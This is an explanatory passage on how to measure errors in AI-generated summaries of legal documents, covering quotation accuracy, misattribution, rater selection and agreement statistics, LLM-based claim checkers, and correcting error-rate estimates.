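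The researchers also found 22 doubtful cases, 15 of them possible misquotations. Some involved only differences in style, such as "fact checking" versus "factchecking". Models got credit for flagging doubtful cases but weren't penalized for missing them, and a study of summaries could score trivial differences the same way. We can't tell from these lists how often lawyers misquote, because the researchers looked only at passages that one model had flagged. The lists do show that a mismatch is not in itself evidence of AI use.

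If a summarizer exactly copies a misquotation from a lawyer's brief, the summary still passes the wording test, because the brief is the source document.

A later Delaware case shows that removing quotation marks may not fix a faulty quotation. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026), Vice Chancellor Lori Will described a brief that the plaintiffs' lawyer revised with a generative AI tool and filed without verifying the citations. The other side pointed out fictitious citations and fabricated quotations, and the lawyer filed a corrected version the next day. According to Will's order of July 1, 2026, the quotation marks around erroneous statements of law were gone from the new version, but the inaccurate descriptions remained.

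For example, the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the principle that fiduciaries (people legally bound to act in another's interest) almost always have financial stakes aligned with those of the entities they serve. Will wrote that this idea does not appear in *Perconti*, which concerns the use of company funds for personal benefit. The lawyer had maintained that the cited authorities were real and supported the brief's arguments. Will's July order required the lawyer and his firm to explain why she should not sanction them, but it did not impose a penalty.

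A study that counted only faulty quotations would have scored the corrected brief as an improvement, even though its false propositions remained. Researchers should therefore check every statement in a summary, with or without quotation marks, and publish the number of quotations alongside the error rate.

### How much a change of wording matters

American libel law has a test for separating harmless changes of wording from serious ones. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc., et al* (1991), the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson said that the journalist Janet Malcolm had invented or altered quotations in a magazine profile of him. The quotations came from their interviews, many of which she had taped. The U.S. Supreme Court held that deliberately changing a public figure's words does not amount to a knowing falsehood unless it makes "a material change in the meaning conveyed by the statement".

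The American Journalism Review's column *The Press & the Law* reports that the Court thought a jury could find five of the six disputed quotations false. The sixth was about a name Masson had adopted. On tape he said he "just liked" it, but Malcolm quoted him as saying "it sounded better", a difference the Court considered immaterial.

One of the other five is closer to context collapse. Malcolm quoted Masson as saying that the head of the Freud Archives had asked him to keep quiet about his dismissal because it was "the honorable thing to do", and then commenting that "he had the wrong man". On the tape, Masson also said the man had told him that he would save face and might eventually get his job back. Without those inducements, Masson seemed to be calling himself the wrong man for honorable conduct. The Court ruled that the difference was material, even though Masson had said the words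 that remained.

The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* reports that a trial jury eventually found some of the statements false and one defamatory, but did not find the recklessness that libel requires. A study of summaries can ignore recklessness, because an error misleads the reader equally whatever its cause.

The Court's test works well as a second check after the wording test, but shouldn't replace it. Reporters often have to tidy up speech, but a judgment is already in writing, so a summarizer has no good reason to change words inside quotation marks. A small change can also be serious in law, as when "must" becomes "may".

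A similarity score also can't show whether a change is material. In an answer about a strike in Birmingham, Perplexity changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation" to "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". Only half of the ten original words match, but the meaning is much the same. Another Perplexity answer included a long quotation, without naming the speaker, in which the criteria for Türkiye to join the EU "remain unmet". The source attributed the statement to the European Parliament and said the criteria "are not up for negotiation". The rest of the quotation appears to match, so it would score much higher than the first, but the change replaced the point that the EU won't relax its rules with a claim that Türkiye had failed to meet them.

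### Asking readers what a quotation means

In *Quoted Out of Context* (2005), the communication scholar Matthew McGlone uses the term *contextomy* for quoting someone's words accurately but without their context, in a way that distorts what the speaker meant. One of his examples is Martin Luther King's hope that people would judge his children by their character instead of their skin color. Opponents of affirmative action have quoted the line as support for their position, although King favored special help for Black Americans.

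To test for this, a rater reads the summary alone and writes down what the quotation means, then does the same with the full passage and compares the two answers. It helps to ask each time whose view the quotation expresses, what it claims, how certain the speaker is, and whether the court accepted it. For the "convincing" quotation, a rater would conclude from the summary that the judge believed the agency, but would learn from the passage that the emails led the judge not to.

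McGlone argues that a distorted quotation can keep influencing how people interpret the words after they see the original context. This suggests a problem with having one rater read both the summary and the source passage. A rater who sees the summary first may read its meaning into the full passage. Reversing the order creates the opposite problem, because the rater may then supply context that the summary lacks.

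It is safer to have one person read only the summary and another read only the passage. A third person can then compare their answers without knowing which text each answer is based on. This takes more time, so a researcher with a small budget could reserve it for quotations that pass the checks for wording and speaker but concern a disputed point.

### The Barr letter

A well-known human summary shows how difficult the meaning test can be. On March 24, 2019, Attorney General William Barr sent Congress a four-page letter on the principal conclusions of Special Counsel Robert Mueller's investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election. The public couldn't read Mueller's report until April 18. On the question of whether Donald Trump's campaign had worked with Russia, Barr quoted part of one sentence:

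| Mueller's report | Barr's letter |
|---|---|
| "Although the investigation established that the Russian government perceived it would benefit | *left out* |
| from a Trump presidency and worked to secure that outcome, | *left out* |
| and that the Campaign expected it would benefit electorally | *left out* |
| from information stolen and released through Russian efforts, | *left out* |
| the investigation did not establish that members of the Trump Campaign | "[T]he investigation did not establish that members of the Trump Campaign |
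| conspired or coordinated with the Russian government in its election interference activities." | conspired or coordinated with the Russian government in its election interference activities." |

The quotation's wording is accurate, since the only change is a capital letter, which Barr put in brackets. The attribution is also correct, because he credited the words to Mueller's report.

For the meaning test, someone who read only the letter might write, "Mueller did not establish that the campaign conspired with Russia." Someone who read the full sentence might add that Russia had worked to get Trump elected and that the campaign had expected to benefit from stolen information. They would agree on the main claim but have different impressions of what the investigation found.

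Three days after Barr sent his letter, Mueller wrote to him that it "did not fully capture the context, nature, and substance" of his office's work. In 2020 Reggie Walton, a federal judge, questioned whether Barr had tried to shape public opinion in Trump's favor before people could read the report. The letter also left out Mueller's explanation in the report that saying the investigation "did not establish" something did not mean there was no evidence of it.

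Barr replied that he had never meant the letter to be a full account of the report and had wanted to announce its main conclusions quickly. The omitted words don't contradict the ones he quoted, and careful readers could tell from the bracketed capital that the sentence had begun earlier. He also described Russia's interference elsewhere in the letter and mentioned "multiple offers from Russian-affiliated individuals to assist the Trump campaign".

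It is probably fairest to say that the quotation passes the meaning test on the narrow question of conspiracy, but that the letter left out important context about the campaign. A rater using the six questions for classifying errors would consider the missing context under omission. It would count as an error there only if the missing half of the sentence would reverse a reader's impression, and careful raters could disagree about that.

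Another quotation in the letter is harder to defend. To explain why he had concluded that the evidence did not show Trump had obstructed justice, Barr quoted Mueller's statement that the evidence did not establish the president's involvement in an underlying crime related to Russian interference. Barr argued that this bore on Trump's intent, though not decisively. In the next sentence, Mueller wrote that the evidence pointed to "a range of other possible personal motives" for Trump's conduct. Barr left that sentence out, although it also concerned intent. A rater could have found the omission by reading one sentence past the quotation.

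## Choosing and training human raters

Most legal documents describe a dispute, so the choice of raters can change the error rate measured for any summary. For example, Barr's staff, Mueller's staff and a group of law students would probably disagree about whether the Barr letter left out essential context. The main candidates for raters differ in knowledge, cost and likely bias.

| Rater | Knowledge | Cost | Likely lean |
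|---|---|---|---|
| Person or agency named in the document | Own words and conduct, less about other speakers | Little money, but many won't reply | Toward their own side |
| Author of the document | What the text was meant to say | Very hard to recruit | Toward what they meant, even if they didn't write it |
| Lawyer in the case | The file and the procedure | High | Toward the client |
| Outside lawyer or law graduate | Procedure, but not this case | High | Little stake, but may fill gaps in a summary from legal knowledge |
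| Law student | Some procedure | Moderate | Little stake, but may defer to a supervisor |
| Journalist | Quotation and attribution, often less about procedure | Moderate | May be hard on tools that compete with newsrooms |
| Crowd worker | Usually no legal training | Low per judgment | No stake, but a reason to hurry |

Outside lawyers and supervised law students are usually the best raters. People with a stake in the case can also be useful, and research on newspapers gives some idea of how far to trust them.

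### What sources and reporters disagreed about

In the San Jose survey, Tillinghast showed reporters 200 errors that sources had marked in their stories, leaving out complaints about headlines. The reporters disputed 78% of them. They accepted 46% of the complaints about factual details but only 5% of those about omissions, misquotes and emphasis. Tillinghast concluded that much of what people perceive as error is a difference of opinion.

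Some of the disputes fit that description well. One story said a city would finish expanding its water supply in the summer, and a councilman objected that the work would end in the fall. The reporter replied that the public works director had said late September, which could be summer or fall. In another case, Tillinghast reports, a college newspaper's adviser had talked about beer and wine advertisements, which the story called liquor advertisements. The adviser didn't count beer and wine as liquor, but the reporter did.

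But the reporters were defending their own work. Those over 35 accepted 40% of the complaints, while younger reporters accepted 14%. If the sources had simply been mistaken, the two groups should have disputed similar shares, unless they covered very different stories. Tillinghast thought the gap meant there were probably more errors than reporters would admit. "Difference of opinion" therefore describes some of the disputes, but not all of them.

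A litigant who grades a summary of her own case has a stake in the result, like a source judging a news story that quotes her. If she says the summary underplays her argument, a neutral rater has to check it against the court's judgment before anyone counts an error. The company that sells the summarizer also has a stake, like the reporter who wrote the story, and shouldn't have the last word either.

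Agencies may instead be too lenient, like the sources in Blankenburg's study who were gentler on reporters they knew. According to Porlezza and colleagues, a later study of the same sample found that sources blamed subjective errors partly on a lack of personal contact with reporters. An agency that bought a summarizer or helped design it might be similarly forgiving, though this is a guess, because knowing a reporter isn't the same as being used to software. The risk is more direct when a study compares AI summaries with human ones, since agency staff may know the press officer who wrote the human version.

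An agency's staff may also overlook errors that make the agency look better. A neutral rater should use their marks, like a litigant's, only to find passages to check.

### How much legal training raters need

Zhong and Litman (2025), in *Discourse-Driven Evaluation*, had two volunteers from their research group judge 50 AI summaries of Canadian court opinions. Both had a J.D., the American professional law degree, and at least four years' experience providing legal services. They chose one of four ratings for how well each summary matched the opinion and a reference summary, and were encouraged to write down their reasons. The summaries came from outdated models, but the rating procedure is still instructive.

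The researchers held several sessions with the two graduates to refine the guidelines, and monitored how well the graduates agreed with each other throughout. Zhong then met both graduates in person to settle their remaining differences. They couldn't settle two cases because the graduates, though experienced and involved in refining the guidelines, had read them in different but reasonable ways.

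For those two cases, the researchers averaged the two ratings. This is convenient but hides the disagreement, since a 1 and a 3 on a four-point scale have the same average as two 2s. Another weakness is that members of the same group had developed the summarizers. The graduates had little reason to be lenient, because the study was testing automated checkers, but a study that ranks summarizers should use raters with no connection to any of them.

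Other studies have used raters with less legal experience. In *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (2026), a study of how models handle Vietnamese legal texts, two raters from a team of five law students sorted the errors in each of 480 outputs into nine types. Their *kappa*, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when raters agree perfectly, was 0.72. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of its authors judged GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes and reached a kappa of 0.88. They write that they didn't need specialized legal expertise, because they had the official answer to each question and the relevant legal documents.

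For *Gavel* (2026), a test of how well models summarize long legal cases, annotators without formal legal training picked out items such as settlements and rulings from existing summaries. The researchers first explained the legal terms and worked through examples with them. Each summary took about an hour, even though the annotators didn't have to read any case documents.

These tasks were easier than finding a misattribution in a judgment. Raters who have an official answer know what is correct, and the summaries in *Gavel* were written for lay readers. High agreement also doesn't prove that raters are right. Two people who had never seen a ruling on a motion to dismiss might agree perfectly while both mistaking the court's assumptions for findings.

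A sensible compromise is to have a lawyer prepare a sheet for each document that lists the speakers, the stage of the case, the outcome and the essential points. Trained lay raters could then answer the questions about content and speaker, while people with legal training answered those about legal status, outcome and limits. Raters could use the same sheet for every summary of the document.

### Why crowd workers struggled

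Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, show what can go wrong with cheaper raters. They hired 124 crowd workers to check short AI-written hotel descriptions against longer texts about the same hotels. The workers highlighted words that were incorrect, misleading because they were out of context, or impossible to check against the longer text. Two workers marked each of 496 descriptions. The researchers ran three pilots first, promised a bonus for careful work and spent almost £800.

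The two sets of marks had little in common. Their *F1 score*, which is 0 when no marks overlap and 1 when they are identical, was about 0.11 for hotels with shorter source texts and 0.20 for those with longer ones. When the researchers ignored the type of error and compared only the highlighted words, the scores rose to 0.28 and 0.34, because two people often highlighted the same words but chose different types of error.

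Carelessness explains part of this. Each worker's batch included two obvious errors to test attention, such as a Dubai hotel described as having views across the Hudson River to New Jersey. Only 24% of the workers passed. When the company's own experts reviewed 60 of the passages that workers had marked as errors, they found no error in 32. The researchers suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a detail in the source text marked it as wrong, even though the instructions encouraged them to use the search function. They concluded that crowd work is unsuitable for tasks that combine long texts with potentially subjective judgments. A long court judgment with several speakers is a much harder text than a hotel description.

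The low scores don't show that trained raters would do as badly. Some of the mismatch probably came from the marking method, because one person may highlight a single word where another highlights the whole sentence. Researchers can avoid this by dividing each summary into numbered statements before rating begins. A whole sentence can be too large a unit, since Zhang and colleagues found that some sentences people had judged faithful contained smaller claims with no support in the source.

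### A protocol for rating summaries

The written rules should give at least one passing, one failing and one borderline example for each of the six questions. The borderline examples matter most, and "The court found that the agency did not conceal the audit" would be a good one. The rules should also let raters answer "unclear" so they don't have to guess.

The raters then try the rules in a pilot on perhaps ten summaries that won't be part of the main sample. Real errors may be too rare to test the rules, so the researcher should plant some errors in these summaries. If 3% of statements are wrong, 200 statements will contain only about six errors, and perhaps none will involve a dissent. After the pilot, the raters discuss every disagreement, and the researcher rewrites any rule they interpreted differently. A second pilot with new summaries shows whether the changes worked. After that,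 the rules should stay fixed. If the researcher has to change one during the main study, the raters must recheck the statements it affects.

In the main study, two people rate every statement without seeing each other's answers. Both have the full document, since an excerpt might leave out the line that attributes a claim or the page where the court rejects it. They take notes on the document before opening the summary. For each error, the rater explains it in one sentence and cites the page of the relevant passage. This takes time, but it makes disagreements much easier to settle.

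The raters shouldn't know whether a person or an AI wrote the summary, or which tool or prompt produced it. The researcher should remove logos and stock opening phrases and give all the summaries the same layout, without touching the sentences under test. This blinding won't always work, because some models have a recognizable style. To check it, the researcher can ask raters at the end to guess whether a person or an AI wrote each summary. If half the summaries came from people and raters guess correctly about half the time, the blinding probably worked.

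Raters also should not see other people's verdicts. Zhang and colleagues hid both the models' predictions and the original human labels from the person labelling individual sentences. The order of the summaries can matter too. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), three senior law students assessed GPT-5.4's analyses of European Court of Human Rights cases. The students saw two analyses of a case side by side, in random order, and every version appeared equally often. Raina and colleagues warn that this layout may still have affected the scores, because an average analysis can look good beside a poor one. A study that needs an error rate for each tool should show one summary at a time and vary the order between raters.

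When the raters disagree, a third person with legal training should decide. Researchers often hold a meeting instead, as Zhong and Litman did. Meetings help find gaps in the rules, but a senior or more confident rater may win the argument without having the better case. It is safer for the third person to read the document and both raters' written reasons without knowing who wrote which.

The researcher should keep both raters' original answers, the final decision and the reason for it. Some cases will remain unresolved, and the researcher should mark them as unresolved. Forcing a decision or averaging the answers would make the results look more certain than they are.

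### Measuring agreement

Suppose two raters check 200 statements and get these results.

| | Rater B marks an error | Rater B passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A marks an error | 18 | 7 | 25 |
| Rater A passes it | 13 | 162 | 175 |
| Total | 31 | 169 | 200 |

The two raters agree on 18 + 162 = 180 statements, or 90%. This figure is high mostly because many of the statements were easy to pass. Two people who passed nearly everything without reading it would also agree most of the time.

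Kappa allows for this by estimating how often the raters would agree by chance. Rater A marks 12.5% of the statements as errors and rater B marks 15.5%. If they chose statements at random at those rates, both would mark the same statement 0.125 × 0.155 = 1.9% of the time and both would pass it 0.875 × 0.845 = 73.9% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore about 75.9%. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to 100% that the raters actually covered:

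(0.900 − 0.759) / (1 − 0.759) = 0.59

Agreement is 90% but kappa is only 0.59 because errors are rare. If half the statements had been wrong, with 90 marked by both raters, 90 passed by both and ten marked by each rater alone, agreement would still be 90%, but chance agreement would be only 50% and kappa would be 0.80. When nearly every statement is correct, chance accounts for most of the agreement, and a few disputes lower kappa sharply.

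The law students in the human rights study are an extreme case. They agreed 97% of the time on whether each expected step of the reasoning appeared in the model's analysis, but kappa was just 0.14. The steps were almost always there, so the students would have agreed about 96.5% of the time by chance. There were too few missing steps to show whether the students could recognize one, so the low kappa doesn't mean they were careless.

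For this reason, researchers shouldn't reject a set of ratings just because kappa falls below a fixed threshold. They also can't fairly compare kappas from studies with different error rates. The 0.88 in *Beyond Case Law* comes from a test in which people judged 28% of the answers incorrect, so chance agreement was lower than it would be for a summarizer that rarely fails.

*From Judgments to Issues* (2026), in which two annotators scored a model's descriptions of the legal issues in judgments, calls kappa unstable and uninformative on its own when most items get the same rating. It relies instead on Gwet's AC2, which is less sensitive to this problem. AC1, the yes-or-no version, would be 0.87 for the 200 statements. But Gwet's measures can also make agreement look stronger than it is. On one five-point scale in that study, the annotators chose exactly the same score only 64% of the time,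 yet AC2 was at least 0.93 on every scale, partly because it counts near misses as partial agreement.

The best solution is to publish all four counts, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer and see how well the raters agreed about errors in particular. Rater A marked 25 errors and rater B marked 31, and they both marked 18 of the same statements. These shared statements account for 36 of the 56 marks, so agreement on errors was 64%, compared with 94% on correct statements. The 64% is also an F1 score, but it cannot be fairly compared with the hotel study's scores, because those workers had to choose which words to highlight.

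The kappa of 0.59 is also uncertain. By a standard approximation, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.41 to 0.76, and it would be wider if the errors came in clusters. Testing whether new rules improved kappa from 0.59 to 0.65 would require far more than 200 statements.

The researcher should also calculate agreement separately for each of the six questions. Raters will probably agree more about speakers than about missing context, because they can usually check the document to see whether a phrase came from the complaint or the court. To decide whether an omission would mislead someone, they have to imagine a reader who knows only the summary. One rater may imagine a lawyer who would never mistake an allegation for a finding, while another imagines a member of the public. The San Jose reporters were far more willing to accept factual complaints than other kinds, which is consistent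 with this prediction, though they were judging their own stories.

If raters often disagree about speakers, the rules are probably unclear or the raters need more training. Disagreement about missing context is harder to fix, but a more specific question helps. Raters are likely to agree more often when asked "Would a reader of this summary think that the agency lost?" than when asked "Is important context missing?"

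### Careless raters and ambiguous documents

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates disagreements caused by the difficulty of the item from those caused by a rater's lasting habits or by momentary lapses due to tiredness or distraction. In a legal study, for example, a judge might write "the plaintiff alleges" on page 12, and a rater who looks only at page 14 might mistake the plaintiff's account for the court's. This would be a lapse, because the document is clear and the rater would probably withdraw the answer after seeing page 12.

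Suppose that a judge finishes describing the complaint and writes, "The emails suggest that officials knew about the audit," and the next paragraph begins the court's analysis. The document is ambiguous because the sentence could be the plaintiff's last argument or the judge's first observation, so two careful raters could reach different answers and stand by them.

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, developed a way to tell annotation errors from legitimate disagreement. Four annotators judged 500 pairs of short texts, deciding whether the first showed the second to be true, showed it to be false or did neither, and gave a one-sentence reason for each answer. At least a month later, they saw everyone's answers and reasons, including their own, with names removed, and said whether each reason made sense. The researchers counted an answer as an error if none of the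 people who had given it still accepted their own reasons for it. They treated all other answers as legitimate readings, even when they conflicted.

On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators' agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 once the researchers removed any reason that its own writer had rejected. It reached 0.69 when they kept only the reasons that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. Some of this rise was inevitable, because removing unpopular answers removes disagreement. But differences remained among the answers they kept, which suggests that some of the texts allowed more than one reading. Chew and colleagues applied their own model to the same data and found that the items varied more than the annotators did.

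The method can misclassify a change of mind as a careless mistake. One text said that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece. An annotator decided that this contradicted the claim that preprints could cost as much as $5, but later rejected that reasoning, presumably because a lowest price doesn't rule out a higher one. Under the researchers' rule, the original answer counted as an error, even though two colleagues, half the group, still found the reasoning convincing.

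The method is also slow. The first round took each annotator about 26 hours and the second about 15. A study of legal summaries could limit the second round to disputed statements, which are 20 of the 200 in the example. The third person would then review any statements the raters still disagreed about.

Repeating a few statements later in the study, without telling the raters, helps to identify lapses. If a rater gives a different answer the second time, one of the answers was probably a slip. If one rater consistently marks statements that everyone else passes, they may be applying a rule differently and need more training. If two raters disagree, and both repeat their original answers and can point to text that supports them, the document is probably ambiguous. But the researcher should first check whether the rules caused the disagreement, as they did in Zhong and Litman's two unresolved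 cases.

Suppose the third person reviews the 20 disputed statements and decides that nine are errors that one rater missed, five are correct statements that one rater marked by mistake, and six are ambiguous. Adding the nine to the 18 errors that both raters found gives 27 clear errors, or 13.5% of the statements. The six ambiguous statements are another 3%. The researcher should publish both percentages and separately report the raters' 14 mistakes (nine missed errors and five wrongly marked statements) as a measure of their accuracy.

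This total still leaves out errors that both raters missed. To estimate how many there are, the third person could recheck 40 randomly chosen statements from the 162 that both raters had passed. Two errors among the 40 would suggest about eight in all 162, which would raise the rate of clear errors from 13.5% to about 17.5%.

Slips and ambiguity should be counted separately because they call for different responses. Better training or shorter shifts can reduce slips, but new raters would probably disagree about the same ambiguous passages. Counting all six ambiguous statements as errors would also blame the summarizer for the judge's unclear writing. The summarizer might still be partly at fault if it stated one reading as certain when the document left the matter open. The written rules should specify whether that counts as an error of limits, and raters should apply the same rule to human-written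 summaries.

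## Using a language model to check summaries

Human raters can check a few hundred statements, but a large study may have hundreds of thousands, so researchers often use an automated checker, usually a language model. The checker first splits each summary into statements that make sense on their own. It then compares each statement with the source document and labels it *supported* (the document backs all of it), *contradicted* (the document conflicts with part of it) or *unverifiable* (the document neither confirms nor rules out part of it).

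Strong models are good at catching invented content this way. Misattribution is harder for them to catch, partly because the splitting step can remove the speaker before checking starts.

### How splitting can lose the speaker

A statement has to stand alone because the checker may read it without the sentences around it. For example, the checker can't verify "She rejected the argument" until the splitter replaces "she" with the judge's name. The splitter therefore has to rewrite sentences, and a mistake in rewriting can change what the summary claimed.

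In the invented audit case, the court finds no evidence for the complaint's allegation of concealment. Suppose a summary accurately reports, "The complaint alleges that the agency concealed an audit," and the splitter shortens this to "The agency concealed an audit." The checker compares the shortened statement with the court's finding and labels it contradicted, so the study counts an error even though the summary's sentence was accurate.

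The same slip can hide a real error. Suppose the summary includes the sentence "The court read two of the agency's emails as evidence that officials hid the audit," but only Judge Reyes, in dissent, read them that way. If the splitter drops "the court", the checker finds similar words in the dissent and labels the statement supported.

The splitting prompt in *CanLegalRAGBench* requires standalone claims and doesn't mention speakers. One of its examples shortens "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic" to "Charles Babbage was a mathematician and philosopher." The example's low coverage is deliberate, but Babbage was English and not a food critic, so the short version omits the errors a checker should catch. Splitting could remove "the complaint alleges that" in the same way.

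Other methods keep track of who said what. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) tells the model to look for relationships such as "X says Y" before splitting the text, and to keep every quotation connected to its speaker. *AVeriTeC* (2023), a dataset of real-world claims, allows annotators to record the speaker in a separate field, which works only if the checker also reads that field. Claimify, a tool described in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), puts anything it inferred from context in brackets. For example, if a legal summary had named the complaint as the source two sentences earlier, Claimify might produce "[The complaint alleges that] the agency deleted emails." A rater could then see from the brackets that the splitter had added the attribution.

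Keeping track of who made a claim helps only if the checker uses that information. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, argue that a dissent and a controlling statute do not justify the same kind of claim, so an evaluator must consider what each authority entitles a writer to say. The prompt should therefore tell the model to check separately whether the document contains the claim, who makes it there, and whether it is an allegation, a finding or something else. The model should also cite the passage behind each answer so that a person can check it quickly.

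### The audit of browser summaries

Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) used the two-step method on a large scale in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*. Their July 2026 audit covered the summary features in Google Chrome (which uses Gemini), Microsoft Edge (Copilot) and Perplexity's Comet. They sampled 15,000 political articles from 15 American news outlets and kept the 13,777 that all three browsers had summarized successfully, for a total of 41,331 summaries. The browsers generated the summaries in February and March 2026, and GPT-5.5 did the splitting and labeling.

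In an average summary, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The remaining 14.7% were unverifiable.

| | Supported | Contradicted | Unverifiable | Summaries with no faulty sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 88.3% | 1.8% | 9.9% | 25.3% |
| Comet | 83.4% | 2.4% | 14.3% | 42.1% |
| Chrome | 76.6% | 3.3% | 20.1% | 12.1% |

Edge had the best average, but Comet wrote far more summaries with no faults, which is another reason to publish error rates both per statement and per summary. Articles about courts had the highest average of any topic, at 85.7%, though most differences between topics were not statistically significant.

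The researchers tested both steps against human judgment. One annotator checked 206 split sentences and found 204 accurate. The researchers had instructed the model to preserve attribution and hedging when splitting, which probably helped. For the labels, two people independently judged 269 sentences and agreed on 87%, with a kappa of 0.67. After they resolved their disagreements, one of them labeled another 611 sentences alone. GPT-5.5 matched the human labels on 94% of all 880 sentences.

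About 81% of the sentences were supported, so a checker that passed every sentence would have matched the human labels about 81% of the time. GPT-5.5 did much better, at 94%, and its F1 score of 0.91 suggests that it caught most of the faulty sentences. But neither figure measures how well it detected attribution errors.

Attribution errors were common. The annotator sorted the 163 faulty sentences in the sample by cause:

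| Cause | Contradicted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution error | 11 | 40 |
| Overclaim or overinterpretation | 0 | 37 |
| Inaccurate wording | 6 | 21 |
| Accurate context from outside the article | 0 | 19 |
| Other text on the web page | 0 | 19 |
| Made-up claim | 1 | 8 |
| Correction of the article's own mistake | 1 | 0 |

The 51 attribution errors were the largest group, at 5.8% of all sentences. Many arose when a browser merged two people's claims, so that "A said X" and "B said Y" became "A and B said X and Y". In one article, for example, a single rights advocate predicted that around 200 immigration agents would start raids in Chicago before dawn. The summary attributed those details to rights advocates and local officials.

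Xia and colleagues consider most of the inaccuracies relatively minor. That may be fair for news, but a legal summary that merged two parties' claims in this way could say the defendant admitted something that only the plaintiff alleged. But many of the 17% of sentences that GPT-5.5 did not label "supported" were probably harmless. In the human-checked sample, 38 of the unverifiable sentences contained accurate background or text from elsewhere on the page. One "contradicted" sentence gave the correct title of Anthony Fauci's book, which the article had got wrong.

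The labeling prompt would need changes before being used on judgments. It instructs the model to disregard references to the article's author, outlet and date, but in a judgment, the author of an opinion is often the most important thing to verify. The prompt also has the model check whether the article supports every fact in a sentence, but not who made each claim. A model could therefore reasonably pass a sentence that repeats an allegation without attributing it, because the allegation appears in the text.

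Checking sentences one at a time also misses some context collapse. The researchers looked at 159 neutral articles that all three browsers had summarized more negatively. The summaries brought the criticism forward and left out much of the mitigating context, mostly without adding false information, so every sentence in such a summary could pass. To find missing context, the checker has to go through the list of essential points and ask whether the summary includes each one.

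### Tests on legal text

Many of the problems a checker flags in legal text may be false alarms. In *CanLegalRAGBench*, models answered questions about Canadian case law and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the answers. The researchers reviewed 25 statements that the checker had flagged as unsupported in answers by Google's Gemma, which had received the relevant decisions. About 42% of the flagged problems were false alarms. The share was about 60% in another sample of 25, from answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote using documents chosen by a search.

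Most false alarms concerned sentences that introduced the question or combined several decisions. Gemini flagged one sentence that only described the user's question, because no court decision contained it. Another false alarm came from the rewriting step, which had swapped the government for the employer, so the checker tested a claim that wasn't in the answer.

The checker also caught serious errors. One answer presented the minority opinion in *Canada v. Vavilov* as the binding majority opinion, and another softened "shall not" to "may not". But these reviews covered only flagged statements, so they can't show how many similar errors the checker missed.

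*TriBench-Ko* tested models on both sound and faulty statements, so its results show how often they missed errors. A.X 3.1 Light, the model that accepted a reversed ruling, answered "yes" to every statement. GPT-5.4 accepted 86% of the sound statements and rejected 87% of the faulty ones. GPT-4o accepted 85% of the sound statements but rejected only 65% of the faulty ones. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 98% of the sound statements but rejected only 5% of the faulty ones. A test that used only sound statements would have ranked Llama above GPT-5.4.

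On the items about omissions, the average of GPT-5.4's scores on sound and faulty statements was only 58%, and guessing would have given 50%.

*When Citations Mislead* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) includes a direct test of whether language models can detect misattribution. Demir and Canbaz used a language model to write 3,396 short claims about recent decisions of New York's highest court, some supported and some deliberately wrong. Some of the wrong claims credited the majority's holding to a dissent, or the reverse. The best of the seven models tested labeled up to 97% of all the claims correctly. Models had more trouble detecting missing support than contradiction, and their performance fell most when claims included plausible citations to cases that the decision never mentioned. The 97% covers all types of claims, not just misattribution, and planted errors may be easier to spot than a summarizer's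 own mistakes.

### What the checker needs to see

Giving the checker the source text can matter more than paying for a better model. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, October 2026), a study from the company Hosho, compared three checking models whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items flagged and the share of sound items passed, so guessing scores 0.5. On LLM-AggreFact, a collection of labeled claims, the models scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the source text and 0.775 to 0.795 with it.

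Adding a good human summary for comparison, such as the syllabus published with most U.S. Supreme Court opinions, can lower the checker's precision (the share of its complaints that point to a real error). When Kumar and colleagues tested this on news summaries, giving the checker the article raised its precision, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. The checker may have treated harmless differences from the reference as mistakes.

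They also found that checking claims against only the closest passages, about 11% of the source, caught 98% of the errors found with the full source. This shortcut would save money, but it is risky for court judgments. The closest passage to "the agency concealed an audit" is probably the allegation itself, while the court may reject it 40 pages later in different words. Providing the whole judgment is safer. If it is too long, the checker should at least get the selected passages along with the sheet listing the speakers, the stage of the case and the outcome.

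Two simpler changes reduced false alarms. When the researchers numbered the source sentences and made the model cite one for each error it reported, false alarms fell by about 14%. Telling the model what requirements the text had to meet reduced false alarms the most, which is a good reason to include the raters' written rules in the prompt. None of these tests used court judgments, so a legal study should confirm the effects on its own documents.

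### Correcting the error rate

A checker misses some errors and flags some correct statements, so the share of statements it flags can differ from the share that are wrong. A researcher can correct for this by using statements that people have already rated to measure the checker's *sensitivity* (the share of real errors it flags) and *specificity* (the share of correct statements it passes).

The flagged statements are the errors it caught plus its false alarms:

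flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Suppose a checker flags 12% of statements and has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95. The estimate is:

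(0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.65 = 10.8%

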